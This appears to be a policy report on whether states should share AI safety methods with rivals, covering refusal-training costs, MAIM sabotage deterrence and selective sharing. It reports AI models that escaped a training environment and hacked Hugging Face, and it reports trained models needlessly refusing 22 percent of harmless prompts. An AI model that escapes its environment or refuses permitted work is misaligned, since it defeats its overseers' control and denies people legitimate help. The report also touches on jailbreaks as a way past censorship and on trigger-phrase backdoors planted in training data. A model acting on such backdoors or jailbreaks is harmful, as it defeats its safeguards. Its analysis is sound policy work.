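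Examples with longer reasoning before the refusal lowered accuracy less, to 56.3 percent, but they also prevented fewer harmful answers, which the model still gave 30.8 percent of the time.

The harsher version of this training halves a model's accuracy, so nobody racing for capability would choose to use it. Sharing it with a rival state would therefore neither strengthen the rival nor make it safer. Ouyang and colleagues warned more generally in 2022 that developers might not adopt a technique that greatly reduces performance.

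Researchers have since looked for ways to train refusals with less damage to a model's reasoning ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids most of the damage. An AI grader scores each response to a harmful request on whether the model's reasoning examines the request for danger, the response is free of harmful content, the reasoning and the answer agree, and the refusal offers useful advice. The model trains on these scores and on ordinary reasoning problems at the same time.

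The two kinds of training can pull the model's parameters in conflicting directions. Call the adjustment that would most improve safety s, and the one that would most improve reasoning r. Each is a long list of numbers, one per parameter. If the product s·r is negative, the safety adjustment would make reasoning worse, and the method replaces it with:

s − (s·r / r·r) × r

The correction subtracts the part of s that works against r. In a toy model with two parameters, if s is (2, −1) and r is (0, 1), the corrected adjustment is (2, 0). The model still moves the full distance in the direction that affects only safety. The guarantee is approximate because it holds only when each step is small.

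On a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on general tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The score on one coding test fell by six points. The team also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score for recognising danger in its own reasoning rose from 38 to 73, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Needless refusals remain a problem. In a separate comparison, a model trained this way refused 22 percent of harmless test prompts, compared with 5 percent for the model without this training.

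How much capability a rival gains from a safety method depends partly on what it would otherwise have done. A rival that would have done no safety training would gain little from this method, which leaves capability about where it was. But a rival that would have trained refusals with a cruder method would have lost a large part of its model's reasoning ability, and the better method avoids that loss.

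### Sorting the methods

Training on human feedback adds the most capability, while refusal training adds little or even reduces it. Training on written principles probably falls in between. Anthropic's version produced an assistant that crowdworkers preferred, but it also drew on human judgements of helpfulness, so it is unclear how much of the preference came from the principles. The method saves labour because an AI model does the grading for harm. It may also be the most convenient method for a censor because, as Ball and Hackemann note, an owner can change the values by rewriting the guidelines, without collecting new human preferences.

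Monitoring uses a second model or a filter to watch the first model, which stays unchanged. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, a model reads records of AI agents at work and judges whether each was unsafe. Accuracy on this benchmark correlated at 71 percent with one of their two knowledge tests. This suggests that capability improves monitoring, but it is not evidence that monitoring improves capability. A laggard using the leader's monitoring method with its own weaker models would therefore probably get a weaker monitor.

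Evidence is thinnest for tools that inspect a model's inner workings. Ren and colleagues left transparency out because it had no well-established benchmarks. These tools do not usually train the model, so their direct effect on capability should be small. However, AE Studio's list includes a technique that uses features found inside a model to steer its behaviour without retraining. Inspection tools of that kind can be used to control a model, and perhaps eventually to make a better product.

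| Kind of method | Capability it carries | How it could still help a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Training from feedback | High: makes existing abilities far more usable | Better products, more obedient systems |
| Training on principles | Moderate: may improve answers, saves human labour | Values that the owner can rewrite cheaply |
| Refusal training | None or negative, depending on the method | Censorship that is harder to get around |
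| Monitoring | Little | Confidence to deploy, filtering of output |
| Inspection tools | Probably little, with weak evidence | Confidence to deploy, finer control |

### Publicity, rediscovery and shared accidents

Secrecy may come too late even for methods that greatly improve a model's capabilities. OpenAI published its method for training on human feedback in 2022, and Huang and colleagues put their refusal data online. China's draft export controls reflect this limit by exempting technology that is already public. A government could try to withhold the next method, but it would have to recognize the method's importance before its inventors published it.

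Rivals can also invent methods for themselves. Sun and colleagues work mostly at Zhejiang University and at companies in the Ant and Alibaba groups, and a Chinese national science programme partly funded their research. They trained their largest model on 1,024 Ascend chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei. They also used American technology, including OpenAI's GPT-4o as the grader and eight Nvidia chips to train the smaller models. Keeping American papers secret would not have stopped this project. Blocking access to GPT-4o might have slowed it, although another capable model could probably have done the grading. The team published its method, so in this case Western developers can learn from Chinese ones.

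Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most technical advances by one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen, and that computing power matters much more. It estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. It also estimates that the safety laws then under discussion would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model. A country with ten times its rival's computing power could pay that and still train a model about 9.8 times as large as its rival's. On these figures, the leader already has time for some caution without keeping its safety methods secret.

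I would not push this reply too far, because those laws mostly require tests and disclosure.

Solving a hard control problem could take much longer than running tests. A secret can also be worth keeping for a limited time. If the dangerous period of the race lasts only a year and a rival needs six months to rediscover a method, secrecy denies the rival that method for half the period.

A rival's accident also harms the leader. In the earlier example of a careful leader and a careless laggard, the chance of at least one accident was 43 percent if the leader kept its method secret and 24 percent if it published. Secrecy therefore raises the risk of an accident by 19 percentage points. If an official thinks the rival's dominance would be as bad as an accident, secrecy is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of dominance by more than 19 points. If the official thinks dominance would be five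 times as bad, a reduction of about 4 points is enough, so hostility toward the rival can justify secrecy even when it barely affects the balance of power.

### Methods that add little capability

If a method adds almost no capability, the argument from usefulness no longer applies, but the other arguments may still hold, and some may even be stronger.

Resistance to jailbreaks is a good example. Models do not seem to gain it just by becoming more capable, and it would help a rival stop terrorists from extracting weapons advice from its models. But a method that reliably blocks jailbreaks would also help a censor. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", because people in repressive countries can use them to get past a chatbot's restrictions, much as they use a virtual private network to get past a firewall.

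Most of that harm would fall on the rival's own citizens, while the protection against terrorists would extend to everyone. A leader who cares only about their own country's security should probably share the method. A leader who also cares about freedom abroad has a harder choice, but withholding the method would not prevent censorship. The Chinese government already has lists of forbidden questions, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that governments can censor AI by other means, such as banning foreign models. A better method would make that censorship more thorough.

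The argument from reliability is strongest for methods that stop a model from deceiving or defying the people in charge of it. Such a method might not improve any capability score, but it could determine whether an army trusts its AI enough to use it. The same reliability prevents loss of control, which is the reason to share the method. A state therefore cannot share the safety benefit and withhold the military one by redacting a few technical details, as it might if the method happened to contain a trick for faster training.

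Much depends on what the rival would do without the method. If it leaves untrustworthy systems unused, the leader gains an advantage, but the risk is larger than it looks. The rival has to train a system before it can decide not to use it, and systems can do harm during training. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a training environment.

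## The case for relying on the threat of sabotage

Neither publishing a safety method nor withholding it stops a rival from starting a dangerous project. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies instead on the threat of sabotage. If a state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed. The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate.

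### Why a rival's project is a threat either way

A state racing to build superintelligence could lose control of it or use it to dominate its rivals. Either outcome is bad enough to give a rival a reason to stop the project before knowing which would happen. Safety training therefore matters less to this argument than to the arguments for publishing or withholding training methods, because a rival would still have a reason to sabotage a superintelligence that perfectly obeyed its enemy.

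Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the plan's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect the danger to peak during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all AI research and development themselves. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Developers would also be most likely to lose control then, because the systems would be designing their successors with little human oversight. Promises of good behaviour would not help much. For example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

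States could act on these fears because AI projects are easy to disrupt. The most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in datacentres that are hard to put underground because of their size and heat. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down in the race. The possible attacks range from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on datacentres. At the extreme, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, they include wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

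A simple game shows how the threat could make both sides hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The paper rejects this picture, partly because a state can influence whether its rival races, perhaps through carefully designed deterrence.

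Suppose that a state that holds back will sabotage any rival that races. The sabotage works with probability q, and it leaves the racer with 1 instead of 4. Racing alone is then worth:

4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 4 − 3q

This is less than 3, the value of mutual restraint, whenever q is above one third. With these payoffs, even fairly unreliable sabotage would deter a race. The result is sensitive to the payoffs, though, and critics of MAIM dispute both how much a racer could win and how much sabotage would take away.

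### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and Khoja think that states will threaten each other's AI projects whatever anyone recommends. The proposals in their reply and in the original paper try to make those threats more predictable:

- tell rivals which activities would provoke sabotage, and refine these thresholds in talks
- begin with mild interference, so that the rival has a chance to back down
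- build datacentres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people
- avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation
- let rivals verify where chips are, and use AI to help inspect datacentres

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states would not accept a voluntary halt to AI development unless they could detect violations and stop them. They think the threat of sabotage could make a halt possible, because it would give states a reason to build the inspection system that a halt requires. They also oppose a race for monopoly, because a state that tried to win in secret, behind heavy defences, would cause panic among its rivals and could set off an uncontrolled escalation.

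Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it disrupts a project before the project can hurt it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such disruption with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades, but they hope for less from MAIM, which would only need to hold off a destabilising superintelligence project for some years, until states could move to a system that they can verify.

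### The conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay in his own name, draws up a checklist from the literature on deterrence. A threat works if:

- the other state cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the threshold
- the threatening state can monitor the threshold
- it can communicate the threshold clearly
- it has a credible ability to carry out the threat
- it has a credible will to do so
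- the cost it threatens exceeds the possible gain
- the other state responds to costs and benefits at all

Abecassis finds MAIM weakest on the thresholds, the ability to carry out the threat, and whether the harm would exceed the gain. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, have similar doubts based on a comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim usually knows who launched it and can almost certainly hit back. None of this clearly holds for a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison unhelpful because a state that acts in advance does not need to survive an attack and retaliate. This makes some of the differences irrelevant, but a state still has to know when to act.

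### Whether states can see a rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips, computing power and datacentres are the easiest things to count but are unreliable guides to progress. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that owed much of its success to better algorithms and needed considerably less infrastructure than leading American models. Counting chips can also cause false alarms. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack.

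Spying could provide some of the missing information, but a spy who can monitor a project can often also steal from it, so the target may assume that the spy is stealing. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack on weak evidence and so decides to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race itself. They argue that intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects and prepare to attack them in any case, and that inspections would at least give the agencies better information. They add that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice it.

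This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks relations would be calm without MAIM. But a false alarm does more damage if both governments already treat sabotage as the proper response to an alarm.

### Whether the thresholds are clear enough

The main threshold the authors propose is the recursion itself, but a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". It has become more pressing since they wrote. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress may already be visible, because AI engineering now relies so much on coding agents. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a fully autonomous recursion from research in which AI assists people, but there are many stages between the two, and a foreign intelligence service would have to judge which one a laboratory has reached.

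An earlier threshold would leave more time to respond, but one that covered dangerous projects would also cover ordinary products. MIRI's essay explains that AI abilities tend to advance together, so a model trained to be an excellent programmer will probably also be better at AI research. Developers also cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and they often improve it considerably after the main training. Abecassis would therefore place the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. Rivals could monitor those more easily, but the states would have to give up or delay many of the benefits of advanced AI.

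Abecassis also finds the original proposal circular. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections it cannot tell whether its rival has crossed the threshold that would trigger sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with vague thresholds. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. If talks fail to clarify a threshold, a mild first attack could show the rival that it has gone too far. In response to the circularity objection, they say states could begin with espionage and move to inspections later.

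The power grid is a convenient example because a rival gives up very little by leaving it alone. A state that stays well clear of a recursion may believe it is giving up the most important technology in history, so it has much more reason to find out exactly how far it can go.

### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to a version saved before the attack. Abecassis also notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other covertly, and both continue developing AI somewhat more slowly. He had yet to see even physical strikes halt AI development in any scenario, though he admits the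 sample is small.

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cutting off electricity instead may not work quickly. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) report in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that backup power kept datacentres running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. They discuss how American authorities might stop an escaped AI on American soil, and a foreign saboteur would not need to wait for a court order. But they also warn that the authorities might struggle to find the hardware an escaped system is running on, and a rival would presumably find it even harder. Sabotage is therefore a way to prevent loss of control, but it would work poorly once control has been lost.

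Sabotage that only delays the racer might not deter it. In the earlier game, a short delay might leave the racer with 3.5 instead of 1, and racing alone would then beat mutual restraint even if the sabotage were certain to work. Higher stakes also make deterrence harder. If sole possession of superintelligence were worth 13 instead of 4, and successful sabotage still left the racer with 1, the sabotage would have to work more than 83 percent of the time to deter racing. Abecassis argues similarly, without the numbers, that a delay seems a small sacrifice to a state that expects permanent security or fears permanent subjugation.

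Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. If rivals threaten to sabotage a recursion in particular, the state may choose a slower and less dangerous way to improve its AI. Defending the project would also take resources away from research. A state that fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate also reveals a good deal about its intentions.

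How much a delay matters also depends on the size of the lead. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month delay could have erased the American lead. But a saboteur catches up only if it keeps developing its own AI during the delay, which is also what is most likely to make the victim retaliate.

### Whether sabotage would lead to war

The worst possibility is that sabotage starts a war. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the fear of retaliation could deter the saboteur too. American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, which would make their threat of sabotage empty, or they might miscalculate and attack anyway.

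In an earlier critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all at the research organisation RAND, warned that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other obsessively for a critical moment that neither could identify with confidence. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first.

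Hendrycks and Khoja regard the pursuit of total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect other people to accept this view eventually, since mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They think the alternative to organised deterrence is worse, because a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Starting with small attacks would at least leave time to negotiate.

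Their account of these small attacks is not entirely consistent. They say that deterrence does not depend on knowing who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing the project is enough to discourage a state from starting it. But if an early attack is also meant to warn a state that it has crossed a line, the state has to know who attacked it. The state may not even notice covert sabotage. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without realising that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

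The political scientist James Fearon doubts a more basic premise. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against an opponent with superintelligence. If so, superintelligence would bring less dominance than the case for MAIM assumes, and rivals would have less reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues caution that states might still be quick to strike in a crisis if they wrongly believed their arsenals were at risk.

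### How likely the standoff is, and what could replace it

Oscar Delaney, who wrote the earlier critique with Wildeford, later estimated the chance that MAIM would come about. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

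0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent

Delaney describes this 25 percent as the chance that MAIM would slow AI by six months or more. But his second estimate already includes such a delay, so on his definitions the chance of the delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States then backs down. That leaves about a 17 percent chance that China's attacks succeed and the United States refuses to give way. On these estimates, sabotage would lead to about two confrontations for every three cases of restraint. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney notes that the United States might also hold back without any attack if it expected one.

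Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, stay competitive and, above all, make its society and AI infrastructure resilient. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience, along with defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is neither to win the race nor to restrict the pace of progress.

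Mazarr's plan includes hiding, dispersing and fortifying AI projects, which is nearly the opposite of what MAIM requires. He can recommend this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, through many small steps that never give one state an overwhelming advantage. He reports that most Chinese experts seem to see the contest similarly. If he is right, threats of sabotage add danger for little benefit. But if a recursion can turn a small lead into dominance within months, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep, and the states would return to something like MAIM without the preparations that might have made it safer.

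Wildeford and Delaney mention a more aggressive option, in which the United States would fortify its projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but it would keep open the possibility of an outright American victory.

### What relying on sabotage implies for safety methods

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats control of self-improving AI as a continuing process. During a recursion, each generation of systems designs the next, and a safety training method that works on one generation may fail on its successor. A leader therefore could not make a rival's recursion safe by sharing a method before it starts. Even a method that kept working would remove only one motive for sabotage, the fear that the rival will lose control of its AI. It might strengthen the other, the fear that the rival will use its AI to dominate, by making that AI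 more dependable.

MAIM requires transparency about where chips are and what datacentres are doing, which is different from sharing safety methods. A government could do either without the other, but keeping its methods secret under MAIM would be difficult in practice. Delaney's list of policies for supporters of MAIM includes avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into a project and disrupt it without using missiles. Rivals who can see that much can probably copy safety methods too. A state that wants to withhold its methods would do better with the fortified projects that Mazarr or Wildeford and Delaney describe, though rivals would then know less about what it was building.

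Safety research also affects how long the standoff has to last. Delaney recommends more of it whether or not one likes MAIM, because it would shorten any pause in AI development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standoff has a 10 percent chance of breaking down each year, and that learning to control superintelligence takes five years if the two countries work separately and three if they share their research. The chance of a breakdown before they finish is:

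- working separately: 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent
- sharing: 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent

This gives supporters of MAIM a reason to share safety research, as long as the research does not also bring a recursion closer. But the calculation assumes that the work on control can be finished. If control is a continuing process, better methods could reduce the danger at each stage, but neither state could safely give up the threat of sabotage until both had inspections they trusted.

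## The case for sharing selectively and on conditions

A government can share safety methods selectively, passing on some kinds of knowledge, to some recipients or on some conditions, and withholding the rest. Supporters of this middle position between full publication and full secrecy think sharing can't be judged safe or unsafe in general, because its effect depends on what the rival receives and what it does in return.

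Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader could hand over all its safety training methods or only those that add little capability. Handing over everything would cut the chance of an accident in the rival's project by 20 percentage points and raise the chance of the rival's dominance by 6. The smaller package would cut the chance of an accident by 12 points and raise the chance of dominance by 1. If dominance is w times as bad as an accident, the net benefit is:

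- everything: 20 − 6w
- the smaller package: 12 − w

If w is 1, the leader should share everything. Once w passes 1.6, the smaller package is better. Sharing everything does more harm than good once w passes 3.3, but the smaller package remains worth sharing until w reaches 12. Selective sharing could therefore be acceptable even to a government that greatly fears its rival, provided that the government can hold back more of the danger than of the benefit.

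### Four risks of cooperating with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues examine which kinds of technical safety work allow this. They define cooperation broadly, so that it includes separate work towards an agreed goal as well as joint projects, and they identify four risks:

- The work could advance the global frontier, making AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the leader.
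- It could expose secrets. For example, two states cannot study how AI might attack a power grid without discussing how the grid works.
- It could give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

Advancing the frontier is different from helping a rival catch up. If both states learn something new and gain equally from it, the frontier moves but the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard learns something the leader already knew, the gap narrows but the frontier doesn't move. A state worried about losing control of AI should be more concerned about advancing the frontier, while a state worried about dominance should be more concerned about narrowing the gap.

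The paper then considers these risks in four areas of safety work.

| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping the rival more | Exposing secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if it only confirms known facts | Inspectors may see sensitive hardware | Backdoors that let a state fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing the topic | States may bend standards in their favour |
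| Infrastructure | Possible, if someone repurposes it | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Depends on what it builds on | Tampering, misuse of computing power |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Serious for techniques that draw out abilities | Depends on the subject | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Bucknall and colleagues rate it as one of the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on because it mostly confirms what the developer already knows. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The main worry is that a state might help design a checking tool and hide a flaw in it. They suggest developing such tools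 in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They are also easier to share, because they record knowledge both sides already have and neither side needs access to the other's systems.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses, and a computing cluster built for safety research could also train a dangerous model. Evaluations are risky because evaluators try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques that achieve this can also improve products. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their reasoning models. Even so, the paper does not advise states to avoid these two areas. Some tests are less risky to share than others, and a test for biased answers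 gives away much less than a test for skill at cyberattacks.

Bucknall and colleagues leave the specific benefits of cooperating in each area to future research, which seriously limits how useful the ratings are for deciding what to share. Cooperating on verification and protocols is easier partly because it transfers little that a developer did not already know, but for the same reason it may do little to make a careless developer's models safer.

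### The four risks applied to training methods

The paper does not rate training methods, so this report makes its own assessment by extending the paper's four risks to them.

Sharing training methods that developers everywhere already use cannot advance the frontier. Sharing a new one might, especially if it makes existing abilities easier to use, as human feedback did for GPT-3. Sheehan notes that technical research on the safety of the most advanced AI has deep roots in the United States and is newer in China, so an equal exchange would probably help China more at present. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would eventually make most of the same discoveries, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. Sheehan adds, though, that future breakthroughs in safety could just as well come from China. If they do, a government that has never shared its own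 methods may receive nothing.

Most of the risk of exposing secrets comes from the data. To train a model to refuse help with biological weapons, a developer collects questions that a weapon-maker might ask, and the grader has to recognise dangerous answers. The leading state could describe the procedure and let the recipient write its own questions. Those questions might be worse, making the recipient's model less safe, but the leading state would not have handed over a guide to the most useful questions.

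Tampering is mainly a danger to the recipient. A malicious sender could slip examples into the training data that teach a model to ignore its safety training whenever a certain phrase appears, or could bias a ready-made grader in a similar way. The recipient might not notice, because the model would behave well the rest of the time. Chinese and American military laboratories would therefore have good reason to refuse each other's training data, however sincere the offer.

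The risks of sharing a method depend heavily on what form a state shares it in. A written description is like a protocol, because the recipient can inspect it and carry it out with its own data. A dataset or trained grader is more like infrastructure. Sharing only the description reduces the risks of tampering and of exposing secrets, but it does little to limit what a rival gains in capability, because a competent laboratory can often rebuild a method from a paper. To limit that gain, a state has to choose which methods to share as well as how much of each.

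### Becoming safer in parallel

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" requires no treaty because each country would act for its own reasons. He thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and that the most important decisions will be domestic. Exchange between the two governments can still make both countries' developers better at safety and show each government what precautions the other is taking. If officials think a technical exchange is too risky, they can discuss general approaches to testing instead.

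Sheehan argues that the two sides do not need to trust each other. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can't simply believe them. But over a long conversation, they can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on guardrails. Sheehan calls this confidence in the other side's understanding, as opposed to its intentions. If leaders in the two countries have no information about each other, he expects them to assume that the other side has abandoned safety to win.

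This part of the argument depends on what each side learns. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use a formal model in which states trade the safety of a military technology against its performance. They find that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on the risk of disaster. This could happen because a leader that discovers it is far ahead can slow down, while two states that discover they are level have more reason to skimp on safety. Sheehan wants the two sides to compare safeguards, which is less provocative than comparing capabilities, though details of tests can reveal capabilities too.

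The exchange could also help the United States regulate AI. China requires developers to register and test models, and Sheehan thinks Americans can learn from this system without copying its controls on speech. RAND gives the example of incident reporting, which all three Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required in some form. RAND considers non-technical subjects like this safer to cooperate on, although better management could also give a state the confidence to use AI more boldly.

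### Sharing how to test without sharing the results

*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) is more specific about what to share. Knight and Singer worry that Chinese models have weak safeguards. In American government tests, standard jailbreaks drew harmful responses from one of DeepSeek's 2025 models 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. Anyone can use such a model to plan an attack, so the United States has a selfish interest in better Chinese safeguards.

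Their rule is to share methods for finding risks but not the findings. The two countries could discuss how to organise a red team, or how to run a laboratory study, with harmless substances as stand-ins, of whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds. They would not share the exact prompts that make a model misbehave or the biological knowledge that would make it dangerous.

Knight and Singer would discuss safeguards external to the model, such as content filters and limits on what an AI agent may do, because these reveal little about how a developer built the model. They would exclude approaches that need access to a model's inner workings. This would leave out much of safety training, which works by changing the model.

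The line is sensible for protecting trade secrets, but it excludes some safeguards that Chinese models most need. Knight and Singer themselves observe that open models dominate China's AI industry. A company can put a filter around a model that it runs on its own computers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, careful filtering of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to strip out of an open model. The document proposes shared filters that keep material relevant to weapons out of that data. Such a data filter might be a good candidate for selective sharing, since its purpose is to remove an ability. The leader would have to describe the filter without giving away a list of what it removes.

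The choice of recipient matters too. Knight and Singer partly blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks on the Americans sending technical experts while the Chinese sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. They recommend including researchers who are close to government but outside it, such as those at Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, and using Britain as a go-between when relations are bad. In the 2026 talks, the American side suggested asking both countries' laboratories to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. Laboratories are probably the most useful recipients of training methods because they train the models, but they are also direct competitors.

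There is some agreement that cooperation should begin with misuse by non-state actors. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese centre for security studies, describes this as the most promising early subject, starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse. Neither government wants to arm terrorists, and a method that stops a model from helping them does little to change the military balance between the two states.

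Gene editing offers a precedent for improving safety without a treaty. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, foreign scientists and international bodies pressed China to raise its standards. China then outlawed unauthorised editing of inherited genes and brought many of its rules into line with Western ones, "at least on paper", as Knight and Singer put it. China might be slower to yield to such pressure over AI, because AI offers it an advantage over the United States, whereas gene-edited babies offered no obvious one.

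### Sharing in return for restraint

Neither Sheehan nor Knight and Singer would require restraint from the laggard in return for the leader's sharing. Brookings argues that the two sides should share information and research regularly, without having to trade concessions. It would discuss red lines only after the two governments had rebuilt some trust, and would handle export controls separately. Sheehan would reject a Chinese offer to do more on safety only in return for American chips, because a half-hearted concession would not produce real work on safety.

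In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a technology race in which the winner keeps most of the rewards but everyone bears the risks. Under the pact they propose, the laggard stays out of one line of research, and the leader shares findings from other lines in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both inspects countries and helps them use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

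No court could enforce such a pact, so each side has to prefer keeping it to breaking it. If the leader only paid the laggard to stay out of the race, the laggard would fall further behind until it was no longer a threat and the leader had no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks its promise, so the leader has a reason to keep it.

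Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for winning are high, the leader and the laggard can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why. Let p be the laggard's chance of overtaking the leader if it races, which shrinks as the gap grows. Winning is worth 100. In a race, each side loses 10 from expected accidents, but the laggard's research also earns it 15 from ordinary products, so it will race if there is no deal. Under a deal, the leader wins unopposed and shares knowledge worth 25 to the laggard, but loses 15 in advantage by sharing it.

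- The leader prefers the deal if 100 − 15 > 100 × (1 − p) − 10, so p must be above 5 percent.
- The laggard prefers the deal if 25 > 100p + 15 − 10, so p must be below 20 percent.

The leader sees no reason to offer concessions if the laggard is too far behind, and the laggard would rather try to win if it is too close. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open models, the kind that dominate in China, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Nobody knows whether that gap is small enough to worry the United States and large enough to discourage China from trying to win.

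This bargain reverses the usual advice about which knowledge to share. Bucknall and colleagues count any help to a rival's capabilities as a risk, but here the leader offers that help in return for restraint. A safety method that adds no capability would be safe to give away but might not secure much restraint. Training methods that also improve products, as human feedback did, would give the leader more to bargain with. The leader could not bargain with a method it had already published, since the laggard would already have it.

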